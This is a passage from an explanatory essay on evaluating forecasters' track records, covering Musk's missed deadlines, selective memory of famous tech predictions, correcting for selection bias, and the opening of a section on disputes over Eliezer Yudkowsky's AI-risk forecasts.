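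Investors sued again in 2023, this time over self-driving. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that the judge found most of the statements forward-looking, too general to sue over, or not false when Musk and Tesla made them. Tesla's lawyers had called several of the statements about timelines and safety "mere puffing", a legal term for optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Electrek reports that the judge accepted this argument.

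The Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld that dismissal on December 2, in a memorandum that does not bind later courts. It found that the investors had not adequately alleged falsity or intent to deceive. On safety, the judges read Musk as claiming only that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports that the same judges refused to rehear the case in January 2026.

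In these rulings, the judges decided that the investors' complaints were too weak to proceed, without finding that Musk believed his dates. Because the judges dismissed the cases at the pleading stage, the investors never got to search Tesla's internal records for the schedules and emails that might have shown what he expected.

### Other people's deadlines

Many other founders also miss their dates, which makes Musk's record harder to interpret. *Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2014) followed 471 design and technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that don't exist yet. All had raised their money and promised delivery before July 2012. Of the 381 projects whose outcomes Mollick could establish, 24.9% delivered on time and 33% had not delivered by the time of the study. Among 200 projects from other categories, such as film and food, 23.4%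 were on time.

Kickstarter founders share some of Musk's motives, since an early date may attract more backers. Mollick asked whether they overpromise on purpose and found little sign of it. Only 14 of the 381 projects had issued refunds or stopped answering their backers. When CNNMoney interviewed the founders of the 50 best-funded projects, they blamed manufacturing problems, shipping, certification and unexpected demand, though founders would be unlikely to tell a reporter that they had made up the date. Projects that raised ten times their goal were about half as likely to have delivered at any given point as those that just reached it, which suggests that many delays came from growth the founders hadn't planned for.

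A later survey makes Kickstarter projects look more punctual. Mollick's *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, which surveyed 47,188 backers, found that about 9% of projects failed to deliver. According to mxdwn Games, 65% of the backers agreed that their reward came on time. But backers used their own idea of "on time", and the survey covered every category, including ones where the reward may be as simple as a book or a recording. Mollick's direct check of promised dates is the better comparison for technology products.

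Large projects usually miss their targets too. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. The share that finished on time must have been higher, because some projects met their schedule but went over budget.

The Kickstarter on-time rate of about 25% lies between Musk's rates of 16% in the Clearer Thinking count and 35% among the goals that the Times could verify. The comparison is rough, because rockets are harder to build than watches and the counts used different rules. Still, people who promise new products normally seem to miss most of their deadlines, perhaps because they are optimistic about their own projects. Some of Musk's delays stand out for their length. His self-driving dates were wrong by years, while the late Kickstarter projects were 2.4 months behind on average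 when Mollick checked.

### Can a founder disown a missed date?

A defender of any founder could excuse every missed deadline by calling it a target rather than a forecast. Greenberg and M. considered the defence that Musk's dates are marketing or a way to motivate his staff, but rejected it because Musk has said he aims for dates he has an even chance of meeting.

Another, more general reply applies to founders who have never explained their dates. When a founder says a product will arrive next year, most listeners assume the founder expects it to, and some pay for software in advance, turn down another job or buy shares as a result. If the product is late, either the founder believed the date and forecast poorly, or the founder misled them on purpose. They lose just as much in both cases and should discount the next date, but deliberate deception also gives them reason to doubt the founder's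 other statements.

A founder who says that the missed dates were only targets can't then cite the dates they met as evidence of foresight. The puffery defence has the same weakness. If no reasonable investor would rely on a statement about when self-driving will arrive, other people have little reason to rely on it either.

How far listeners were misled depends on the wording and the audience. "We aim to ship in June" is plainly a target, while "I'm confident we will ship in June" is a prediction. A shareholder who has watched Musk for ten years probably adjusts his dates automatically, but a first-time customer may not know to. Regulators have been stricter than the judges in the investors' cases, at least about product names. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the California DMV's decision that Tesla's use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability"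 in marketing was misleading. Drivers are also suing over the "self-driving" label. Mealey's *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair ‘Self-Driving’ Claims* (2026) reports that their representative asked the Ninth Circuit in April 2026 to let them continue as a group.

This reply seems right about the founder's public statements. People may fairly judge someone on a date presented as a forecast, whatever the motive. But it doesn't show that the founder is bad at forecasting, because a founder who knew the likely date all along and announced an earlier one for strategic reasons would deserve the same criticism. Critics who say that Musk can't tell how long things take and defenders who say that he knew better both need evidence about his private expectations, and so far neither side has much.

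Founders could avoid most of this argument by announcing two dates, the one they are aiming for and the one they would bet on at even odds. In the model above, they would tell the staff 12 months and everyone else 24 months.

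## Which predictions the public remembers

A founder who announces two dates can't control which one people remember. Reporters choose which public predictions to cover, and other people choose which to repeat, often years later. Whether a prediction came true affects both choices, so the predictions most people can recall may have a very different hit rate from the full public record.

### How admirers keep the hits

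The American astrologer Jeane Dixon became famous for predicting in 1956 that a Democrat would win the 1960 presidential election and would be assassinated or die in office. John F. Kennedy won and was assassinated in 1963. The mathematician John Allen Paulos named the "Jeane Dixon effect" after her. He used the term for people's tendency to remember accurate predictions and forget the others, according to the St. Louis Beacon's *Just how good are the odds-makers?* (2010). The Skeptic's Dictionary puts more of the blame on the mass media, for hyping a few correct predictions and ignoring the many wrong ones.

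The Straight Dope counts about a dozen supposed successes in Dixon's career, compared with hundreds of false predictions, such as that the Soviet Union would be first to land on the moon. Some of the successful predictions were very vague. In 1989 Dixon said that a shipping accident would make headlines in the spring, which admirers took to mean the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

The historian Donnelly (1983), in *People's Almanac Predictions*, found a way to measure the effect. In 1975 *The People's Almanac*, a popular reference book, listed the past successes and failures of 15 psychics. It also printed new predictions that psychics, including Dixon, had recorded for the next few years. Donnelly checked the 72 predictions that were due by the end of 1981:

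| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past predictions, as the almanac listed them | 67 | 45 | 7 |
| Predictions recorded in advance | 4 | 66 | 2 |

The psychics were right in 56% of the past predictions listed in the almanac, but in only 6% of the predictions they had to record in advance. Dixon got none of her four right. If the psychics were no more accurate before 1975 than after, their correct predictions were about 25 times more likely than their wrong ones to make the list.

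Some of that difference probably comes from generous grading, though. In a later edition, a psychic predicted that the health of Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, would steadily decline and leave him unable to perform his duties after 1980. Assassins killed Sadat in October 1981. Donnelly graded the prediction as wrong, but pointed out that an admirer could easily reinterpret it as correct.

Admirers of founders can make the same kind of selection without being dishonest. ABC News' *The Quotable Bill Gates* (2008) collects remarks by the Microsoft co-founder from speeches and interviews, and describes him as a "visionary". In a 2006 remark, Gates recalls dreaming of a computer on every desk and in every home, and says that much of the dream has come true. This is a fair reason to admire Gates, but the collection can't show how many of his other dreams didn't come true.

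### Why critics keep the misses

Scientific American has a collection of the opposite kind. It includes Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would be solved within two years, and his 1987 belief that OS/2, an operating system few people remember today, was destined to be extremely important. Gates would seem a terrible forecaster to someone who read only this collection and a very good one to someone who read only the other, but neither reader would know how often he was right.

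Collections of experts' blunders are in steady demand, and publishers have sold whole books of them. Snopes, a fact-checking site, suggests that people find these blunders comforting because they imply that successful people were just lucky and that anyone could have done as well.

Dixon's critics also selected which predictions to report. The Skeptic's Dictionary lists some of her failures and admits to having been "selective", on the grounds that anyone who makes so many predictions will sometimes be right. That defence is reasonable for Dixon because Donnelly and others looked at predictions that nobody had picked for being wrong, but it would not be reasonable for a founder whose other predictions nobody had checked.

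Admirers and critics both ignore cautious claims. If a founder gives a product a 60% chance of launching within three years, nobody will call the prediction visionary when the product launches or a blunder when it doesn't. So even if the public remembered hits and misses equally well, it would mostly remember bold predictions, which are harder to get right.

People who repeat a prediction can also make it bolder by leaving out the speaker's doubts. Gizmodo's *7 famous quotes about the future that are actually fake* includes a shortsighted remark about computers by the mathematician John von Neumann, and notes that he recognised "in the same breath" that he was almost certainly wrong. Leaving out such a caveat is particularly unfair in an argument about overconfidence, because overconfidence depends on how sure the speaker claimed to be.

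### Three famous blunders and their sources

Three remarks by heads of computer companies appear on many lists of failed predictions. USENIX's *Who said that?*, a conference slide, presents all three as real, and so does a blog at the Darden School of Business. None of the three is a reliable quotation:

| Speaker | Famous version | Supposed year | Earliest known version | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
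| Thomas Watson, IBM | "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers" | 1943 | 1965 | Unsupported |
| Bill Gates, Microsoft | "640K ought to be enough for anybody" | 1981 | 1985 | Probably misquoted |
| Ken Olsen, Digital Equipment Corporation | "There is no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home" | 1977 | 1982 or earlier | Context missing |

Nobody has found Watson's remark in a document from the 1940s. In *Did I.B.M. Really See a World Market “For About Five Computers”?*, Shapiro, who edits a dictionary of quotations, could trace it only to a 1981 book of mistaken predictions. The German magazine Der Spiegel had attributed a similar estimate to Watson in 1965, 22 years after he supposedly made it.

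IBM says people misunderstood what Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders at a 1953 meeting. He said IBM had taken plans for one new machine, the 701, to about 20 possible customers. It expected five orders and got 18. IBM had underestimated only the first orders for a single product, and Watson Jr. was reporting good news. The IEEE Computer Society calls the famous version "probably apocryphal" in its biography of the elder Watson.

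Other people did make similar predictions. In 1946 Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and the head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wrote that one machine might well be enough for the whole country. Hardly anyone quotes him. Such a mistake makes a much better story when it comes from the head of IBM, which may be why people attribute it to Watson.

With each retelling, Gates's remark about the 640-kilobyte memory limit on early IBM personal computers became less like an admission of a past mistake and more like a foolish prediction. Shapiro (2010), in *640K ought to be enough for anyone*, found its earliest known form in a 1985 InfoWorld editorial, where Gates says that when Microsoft set the limit, "we thought nobody would ever need that much memory". Shapiro reads this as a matter-of-fact account of what people had once believed. By 1988, an InfoWorld writer had Gates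 saying that 640K was more than anyone needed, and in 1990 the magazine printed almost exactly the famous version.

Gates denied the quotation in 1996 and told Bloomberg that he had said the opposite. His denial of the exact words is believable, but he probably went too far in claiming the opposite. *Did Bill Gates say 640K ought to be enough for everyone* cites a 1989 recording in which Gates recalls feeling, in 1981, that he was providing enough freedom for ten years. So he probably did predict that 640K would be enough for ten years, which was too optimistic if people were already complaining in 1988. But that is a much smaller error than predicting it would be enough forever.

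Olsen's case is less clear. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, found that a 1984 book of experts' blunders made his remark about home computers popular. The book's source was David Ahl, who said in a 1982 conversation that Olsen had made the remark at a convention in 1977. Ahl also recalled a company meeting where he proposed selling personal computers and Olsen objected that nobody had any use for one at home. Both accounts depend on the memory of Ahl, whose plan Olsen had blocked. O'Toole's follow-up, *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (2017), credits other researchers with finding citations in Creative Computing, but Ahl founded that magazine, so these may not be independent of him.

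Olsen later explained that he had objected to a central computer controlling everything in the house, down to recording what people took from the refrigerator at night. He pointed out that his own family had used computers at home almost from the start. Snopes accepts this explanation and treats the usual reading as a legend. It is plausible, but Olsen gave it long after the personal computer had succeeded, and it doesn't fit Ahl's account of the meeting very well.

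People still quote the line even though its context has been corrected. Afifi-Sabet, in *There is no reason for any individual to have a computer*, presents it as a quote of the day and calls it a "seemingly stunning miscalculation", with Olsen's explanation further down. Afifi-Sabet adds that the remark was wrong even if Olsen meant smart homes, because they have become popular, though full automation has proved too expensive for most people.

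A better example of poor forecasting by Olsen is far less famous. O'Toole found a 1983 Business Week article in which Olsen expects the personal computer to "fall flat on its face" with business customers because they need to share files. O'Toole had seen only a fragment of the article online and had not yet checked it on paper. The prediction is specific about the product and market, includes a reason, and was badly wrong. Gates's claim about spam is also easier to verify and grade than the line about memory that made him notorious. Fame is therefore a poor guide to which of their errors were real, and correcting the famous quotations doesn't show that Olsen and Gates were good forecasters.

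Misquotation may be common on lists of failed predictions. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that Kevin Maney, a journalist who wrote a book about Watson, checked about six famous technology quotations and found that only one was genuine. Misquotation is less of a concern for Musk's critics, because so many of his predictions survive in his own posts or on video, but they still have to show that they haven't selected only the failures.

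### Whether people correct for selection

A biased collection of predictions can mislead readers who don't correct for the bias. In several experiments on whether people make this kind of correction, most participants corrected too little.

In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed two groups of people the same five startups, each of which had reached a value of over $1 billion. One group saw a founder of each company who had graduated from college, and the other saw a co-founder who had dropped out. For Spotify, the first group saw Martin Lorentzon and the second saw Daniel Ek. A third group saw no examples.

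The experimenters told participants that there were plenty of examples on the other side, and analysed only the 1,317 people who correctly answered questions about how the examples were biased. Each participant then bet on an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, and would win $1 if that founder's company also reached $1 billion.

| Examples shown | Bet on the graduate | Bet on the dropout |
|---|---|---|
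| Five graduates | 87% | 13% |
| None | 47% | 53% |
| Five dropouts | 32% | 68% |

People who saw examples of dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than people who saw examples of graduates, even though both groups had recognised that their examples were biased. In both groups, over three-quarters said they were at least "fairly confident" in their bet.

The 55 points probably exaggerate how much people's beliefs changed. Someone with no opinion still has to bet on one of the founders, so a slight influence can decide the bet. The stakes were also tiny, because the experimenters gave each founder a 1 in 500 chance of success, which made the bonus worth a fifth of a cent on average. But participants also rated their confidence, which gives a finer measure. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), people who saw graduates averaged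 45 and people who saw dropouts averaged −21. That is still a large difference from five examples that everyone knew were biased.

Real investors often face a similar problem, because they see how funded projects turned out but not how rejected ones would have done. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had people play an investment game in which they could learn from other players' outcomes. The study found strong evidence that players ignored how those outcomes had been selected, which made them too optimistic.

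People might fail to correct for missing information because the arithmetic is hard, or because they never think about it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) used an experiment to distinguish these explanations. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added some from the other side. Participants knew these rules and had to pass a test on them.

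In one round, the first number was 150, so nearly everyone guessed high. The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110, and hid two numbers. Participants could work out that both hidden numbers were below 100, and that such numbers average 70. The best estimate was therefore:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who forgot about the hidden numbers would average the four visible ones and say 130. Participants' average answer was 119, about halfway between 130 and the correct answer, 110. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden number. Their average answer was almost exactly 110, so they could do the arithmetic when no numbers were hidden.

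Across all eight rounds, Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the hidden numbers and 1 means ignoring them. On average, participants with hidden numbers scored about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. But about 60% of participants usually either corrected fully or did not correct at all, so many readers of a biased collection may fully allow for the bias while others take it at face value.

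Practice rounds with feedback did not reduce people's neglect of the unseen numbers, but an on-screen reminder to pay attention to them cut it by about half. This suggests that many people can correct for selection once they think of it. A reader who sees a list of a founder's failures could likewise ask which predictions it leaves out.

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to know how much to correct for selective reporting. Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show, but nobody knows how much more likely reporters are to repeat Musk's failures than his successes. Readers usually know about some of his successes already, though, which may keep a one-sided list from misleading them. Lifchits and colleagues' experiment on founders tested success stories. They expect similar effects in many other social decisions, but they did not test whether five failed predictions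 would make people distrust a forecaster's sixth.

### What a complete search can repair

The surest way to correct for selective memory is to go through all of a founder's old posts, as the New York Times reporters did with Musk's. This also recovers each prediction's original wording, its date, and any doubts the founder expressed. It would have settled the arguments about Watson and Gates if they had posted their predictions online.

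But a search can't always recover the outcome (the reporters could not verify a third of Musk's goals), and it can't find predictions that a founder never made in public. Suppose a founder makes 1,000 predictions in a year:

| Predictions | Number | Came true | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated by the press | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Made in public | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Full record | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

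These numbers are invented, and a real founder's private predictions could be worse than the public ones. In this example, a perfect search of the founder's public statements would raise the estimated hit rate from 8% to 25%. That is the correct rate for public predictions, but it is far below the 70% for public and private predictions combined.

Asking the founder to recall the other 960 would not help much either. In the 1970s, psychologists asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to remember their estimates. People generally remembered giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened. A founder who sincerely remembers privately expecting a delay may be making the same mistake.

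## What can be inferred from a selected set of predictions

A reader who knows only some of a founder's predictions can work out the hit rate for all of them if they also know the selection ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely a failed prediction is to enter the sample than a successful one. If reporters repeat 30% of a founder's failures but only 1% of the successes, the selection ratio is 30.

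### How selection changes a hit rate

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the number of hits divided by the number of misses. A forecaster with three hits for every miss has odds of 3 and a hit rate of 75%.

Suppose a founder makes H correct predictions and M wrong ones, and the public learns of a share a of the hits and a share b of the misses. The public then knows about aH hits and bM misses, so:

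Observed odds = aH / bM = (H / M) × (a / b)

H / M is the true odds, and b / a is the selection ratio. Rearranging gives:

True odds = observed odds × selection ratio

For example, say a founder makes 1,000 predictions and 900 come true. If the public hears about 1% of the hits and 30% of the misses, it hears about 9 hits and 30 misses. The founder then appears to be right 23% of the time (9 out of 39), when the real figure is 90%. The formula corrects for this by multiplying the observed odds (9/30 = 0.3) by 30, because the public is 30 times as likely to hear about a miss as a hit. The result is 9, or nine hits for every miss.

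A critic who has the 39 predictions but not the selection ratio can't do this. The same record fits almost any forecaster:

| Selection ratio | True hit rate behind 9 known hits and 30 known misses |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (successes are likelier to become known) | 9% |
| 1 (no selection by outcome) | 23% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 30 | 90% |

A longer record of 90 hits and 300 misses would produce the same table. The fraction of the full record that the public sees does not matter either. If reporters repeated 3% of the failures and 0.1% of the successes, the ratio between those rates would still be 30.

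The formula corrects only for selection by outcome. A critic who collects every prediction a founder made about rockets will get the right hit rate for rockets, since hits and misses are equally likely to be included. That rate may be a poor guide to the founder's other predictions, and no selection ratio can correct for this.

Even a list that favours failures can support some comparisons. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which include far more sick people than a random sample would. As *Bounding bias due to selection* (2018) points out, this doesn't bias the odds ratio, which is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. In the early part of the Hudson Labs list, Musk had 1 hit and 10 misses on self-driving and robotaxis, and 7 hits and 26 misses on everything else, so his odds of a hit on self-driving were about 0.37 times his odds elsewhere. If failures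 were five times as likely as successes to get onto the list in both groups, the true odds in each group would be five times the listed odds, and the ratio would still be 0.37.

This comparison works only if the selection ratio is the same in both groups. *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (2023) discusses medical samples in which the ratio differs, for instance because education affects who volunteers as a healthy participant. Musk's failed self-driving promises are more notorious than his factory delays, so a list drawn from memory would probably exaggerate the gap between the two groups.

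### Selection ratios that researchers have measured

Drug trials are one of the few areas where outsiders can compare a filtered record with the full one. Companies seeking US approval for a drug must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but journals may publish only some of them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the two records for four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive and 15 negative. Journals reported all 15 positive trials accurately, but only 7 of the negative ones. Six of the other eight went unpublished, and a single paper pooled the remaining two and highlighted a favourable result.

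A doctor who read only the accurate reports would have seen 15 successes in 22 trials, or 68%, when the true share was 50%. Here the selection favoured successes. A failure was 7/15 as likely as a success to reach the doctor, so the ratio is below 1. Multiplying the observed odds of 15/7 by 7/15 gives the true odds of 1, or one success per failure.

For 12 older antidepressants, the ratio was much more extreme. Journals accurately reported nearly all of the 37 positive trials but only 4 of the 37 negative ones, so a positive trial was about nine times as likely to be reported accurately. Turner and colleagues think new rules, such as requiring companies to register trials in advance, played a major role in the improvement since then. Someone who used the old ratio to correct the newer record would have been badly wrong. The ratio for Musk may have changed too. Greenberg and M. suspect the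 press has become more hostile to him, which would make unreported successes a bigger problem for his recent predictions than for his older ones.

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, found a way to estimate how much more likely strong results are to be published than weak ones, without seeing the unpublished studies. They used projects in which researchers repeated published experiments and reported the new results whatever they were. If strong and weak results were equally likely to be published, a strong result followed by a weak one should be as common as the reverse. If 60 pairs went from strong to weak and only 2 went the other way, strong original results must have been 30 times more likely to be published.

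Those numbers are only an illustration, but the estimated ratio for experiments in economics and psychology was also over 30. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about 3 times more likely to be published than studies with no significant result. In research on treating children for worms, the data were consistent with no selection. Because the ratio varies so much between fields, nobody can assume it is 30.

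Nobody can rerun a founder's predictions. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) warns that correcting for publication bias often requires strong assumptions about unknown quantities. It is often more useful to ask how large the selection ratio would have to be to change the conclusion, and whether it could plausibly be that large. *Bounding bias due to selection* gives epidemiologists a similar test.

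### How much selection would rescue Musk's record

Greenberg and M. found 7 hits and 36 misses among Musk's dated predictions, while Musk says he aims to be right half the time. If he was right half the time and the search found every miss, it must have overlooked 29 hits. The selection ratio in the formula would then be 36/7, or about 5.

| True hit rate | Selection ratio needed | Successes the search overlooked, if it found every failure |
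|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1 | 0 |
| 35% | 2.8 | 12 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 29 |
| 75% | 15 | 101 |
| 90% | 46 | 317 |

The numbers in the last column are minimums. If the search found only half of the failures, there were 72 in all, and a 50% hit rate would require 65 overlooked successes instead of 29.

A ratio of 5 seems unlikely for this search. The keyword searches of Musk's posts relied on words he chose before anyone knew the outcome, so they should have found hits as easily as misses. The news searches may have favoured misses, but Musk had 218 million followers, many of whom would presumably have been willing to correct the preliminary list. If the list had omitted 29 successes with clear deadlines, readers should have suggested more than the few changes they did.

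The New York Times count provides a rough check. If the 35% on-time rate among its verified goals were also the true rate for the kind of prediction Greenberg and M. collected, their selection ratio would be 2.8. This is probably too high, since their news searches found bolder claims, which fail more often even without selection by outcome. But the 35% leaves out the unverifiable goals. If Musk met all of those that were already due, the ratio would be 7.6, and if he met none, it would be 1.4. So the Times data make a ratio of 5 look unlikely but don't rule it out.

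The threshold of 5 is also somewhat imprecise because it depends on only seven successes. If two of the failed predictions had come true, the threshold ratio would have been 3.8.

A selection ratio of 5, meaning that a failure is five times as likely to be listed as a success, is quite believable for a list that people compile because the failures are funny or infuriating. The satirical tracker MuskOmeter lets visitors submit predictions. Its on-time rate is 11%, and correcting for a selection ratio of about 8 would raise that to 50%. The site has a page of Musk's excuses and a bingo game, so visitors could easily be eight times as likely to submit a failure as a success, though the site's stated aim is to show the overall record.

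The most extreme lists contain only failures, such as Electrek's account of promises that Musk and Tesla missed in 2025. It includes a product demonstration that never took place and another delay to Tesla's electric truck. Successes could not be included, so the observed odds are zero, the selection ratio is infinite, and the formula gives no answer.

The same 7 hits and 36 misses would therefore be weaker evidence of poor forecasting if they came from a collection of famous blunders. Successful predictions were about 25 times as likely as failed ones to be included in the almanac's list of psychics' past predictions. If a critic's list favoured failures by as much, 7 hits out of 43 would be consistent with a true hit rate of 83%.

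### When a list of failures is still evidence

A list of failures can't reveal a founder's hit rate, but it may still be a reason to think that the founder forecasts poorly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, shows when:

Odds of "poor" after seeing the list = odds of "poor" before × (chance that a poor forecaster yields such a list / chance that a good forecaster does)

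If a good forecaster would be almost as likely as a poor one to have such a list of failed predictions, the ratio of those two probabilities is close to 1, and the list should hardly change anyone's mind about the founder's overall forecasting.

Someone who has made many predictions will often have a long list of failures, even if they forecast well overall. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with a long, alarming list of crimes by cardiologists, then explains that the profession was chosen almost at random and that there is no evidence it is worse than any other. The list is long because there are many cardiologists. In a country of a billion people, a critic could name a million robbers even if only one person in a thousand were a robber. The post also argues that nobody can tell from a given number of stories about police brutality whether it is common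 without knowing how many police officers there are in the US. A critic of a founder likewise needs at least a rough idea of how many predictions the founder made.

Suppose a critic produces three predictions that a founder made with 99% confidence and got wrong. A calibrated forecaster gets 1% of such claims wrong. Compare this with an overconfident one who gets 30% of them wrong, and assume that the critic will find three failures if there are three to find:

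| Claims made at 99% | Chance of three or more failures if calibrated | Chance if overconfident | How strongly the list favours "overconfident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 96% | About 960 to 1 |
| 200 | 32% | Nearly 100% | About 3 to 1 |
| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | About 1 to 1 |

Suppose a reader initially saw a 20% chance that the founder was overconfident. After seeing the list, the reader should raise this to over 99% if the three failures came from 20 such claims, to 44% if they came from 200, and not at all if they came from 2,000.

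The founder's confidence in each prediction also matters. If the founder had given those 20 predictions an 80% chance each, even a calibrated forecaster would usually get at least three wrong, and the list would be weak evidence. The original wording is therefore worth checking. Marcus compares two of Musk's AI predictions to show how alike they are, but Musk hedged the date in the April 2024 prediction with "My guess is" and "probably". The other prediction is not due until the end of 2027, so the pair contains only one failure so far. Musk's January 2021 claim to be "highly confident" about self-driving that year is much stronger evidence of overconfidence.

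Similar failures can be more or less telling than varied ones, depending on when the founder made the predictions. Dates announced together may all fail because of a single mistake. But if a founder gives a new date each time the old one passes, every failure is a chance to learn. Musk predicted self-driving cars for the next year or so about nine times in nine years. If he had really given dates with an even chance each time, taking the earlier failures into account, he would have missed all nine only about once in 512 tries. (This assumes that each date had passed before he gave the next, which is only roughly true.)

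Critics picked self-driving because Musk's predictions about it went so badly, which weakens the evidence somewhat. He has made yearly predictions on far fewer than 100 subjects, and even if he had made nine such predictions on each of 100, the chance of at least one complete run of failures by bad luck would be about 18%. The run is strong evidence that he didn't learn from his mistakes about self-driving, but much weaker evidence about his forecasts on other subjects, which the critics had no reason to pick.

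If the total number of predictions is known, a long enough list of failures also limits how high the hit rate can be, no matter how the critic chose the list. In the Times count, Musk can't have met more than 60% of the goals already due, even if he met every unverifiable one. So the reporters can't have just happened to find the failures among goals he was right about 90% of the time. There is no such limit for the private part of his full record, because nobody knows how many predictions it contains.

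### Why judging only dramatic outcomes misleads

People can also select predictions by what happened instead of by whether the forecaster was right. After a financial crash, reporters ask which economists predicted it, and after a product arrives five years late, they look up what the founder promised. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that scoring only cases selected this way can rank a bad forecaster above the best possible one.

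They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster could predict and a part that nobody could. The predictable part accounted for a third of the variation. An ideal forecaster predicted that part exactly. A second forecaster always predicted the long-run average, zero. An "extremist" knew as much as the ideal forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, a huge exaggeration given that about 95% of outcomes were below 1.64.

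| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all the outcomes, the extremist's errors were about four times as large as the ideal forecaster's, but on the highest 5% the extremist did best. Those outcomes averaged about 2.1, largely through luck, and the predictable part averaged only about 0.7. The ideal forecaster predicted only that part and was therefore too low by about 1.4 on average. The extremist added 2.5 every time and so predicted about 3.2 on average, which was too high by only 1.1.

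Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because forecasters who expect to be judged only after a disaster can improve their reputation by always predicting one. They found the same problem when they tested four statistical models of the US economy on real data from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the quarters with unusually high inflation, all four models seemed better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense. The distortion is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, when most of the variation was predictable, the ideal forecaster also came first on the extreme cases.

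How long new technology will take is hard to predict, so the problem applies to founders' deadlines. If a founder's projects take a median of 24 months and the founder honestly announces 24 months each time, about 16% of the projects will still take more than 48 months. A critic who examines only those will find that the founder was far too optimistic about every one. A rival who always says 60 months would have been closer on all of them, even though the founder's estimate is closer for almost four-fifths of all the projects.

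The usual remedy is to group predictions by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains why with supermarket sales. Even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every forecast for an item that sold nothing that day will look too high, because nobody can forecast fewer than zero sales. A manager should instead check whether all the items forecast to sell about ten sold ten on average.

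Judging a founder's forecasting overall requires checking how many of all the projects promised for "next year" arrived on time, not just looking at the ones that became famous for being late. For Musk, the full set would include the Shanghai factory, which opened on schedule, as well as the robotaxis.

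## The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's track record

Most of Musk's predictions have deadlines, so critics can count the ones he missed, but Yudkowsky has made far fewer predictions that can be checked this way. He has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, and in 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He warns that AI will probably kill everyone. Nobody would survive to confirm that prediction, so people can only ever see it as open or wrong. They have to judge his foresight by his other claims, and in 2022 two online posts started long arguments about what those claims show.

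### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from AI as practically certain. It frightened many readers. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought some of them were trusting Yudkowsky too much. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to another smart person who has thought about it for a long time.

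This claim is narrower than saying that Yudkowsky forecasts badly. Garfinkel still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

Two of Garfinkel's examples are clear misses. In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected people to destroy the world with it unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team had built no such AI by the end of 2020.

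The team was also very confident in its technical plans. In its 2001 documentation for Flare, a programming language it hoped to use for AI, the institute promised that the language would solve problems no other language realistically could. By 2005 Yudkowsky was looking for a few "brilliant" people to build an AI from a theory he considered much deeper than the one he had published. Garfinkel later said he had seen nothing significant built on the published theory.

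Both clear misses came from a belief that technology was about to accelerate enormously, so they may be closer to one big mistake than to two independent ones. Garfinkel also understood the fear of nanotechnology to be a large part of the reason for founding the institute.

Garfinkel's other examples are more disputable, because events had not settled them:

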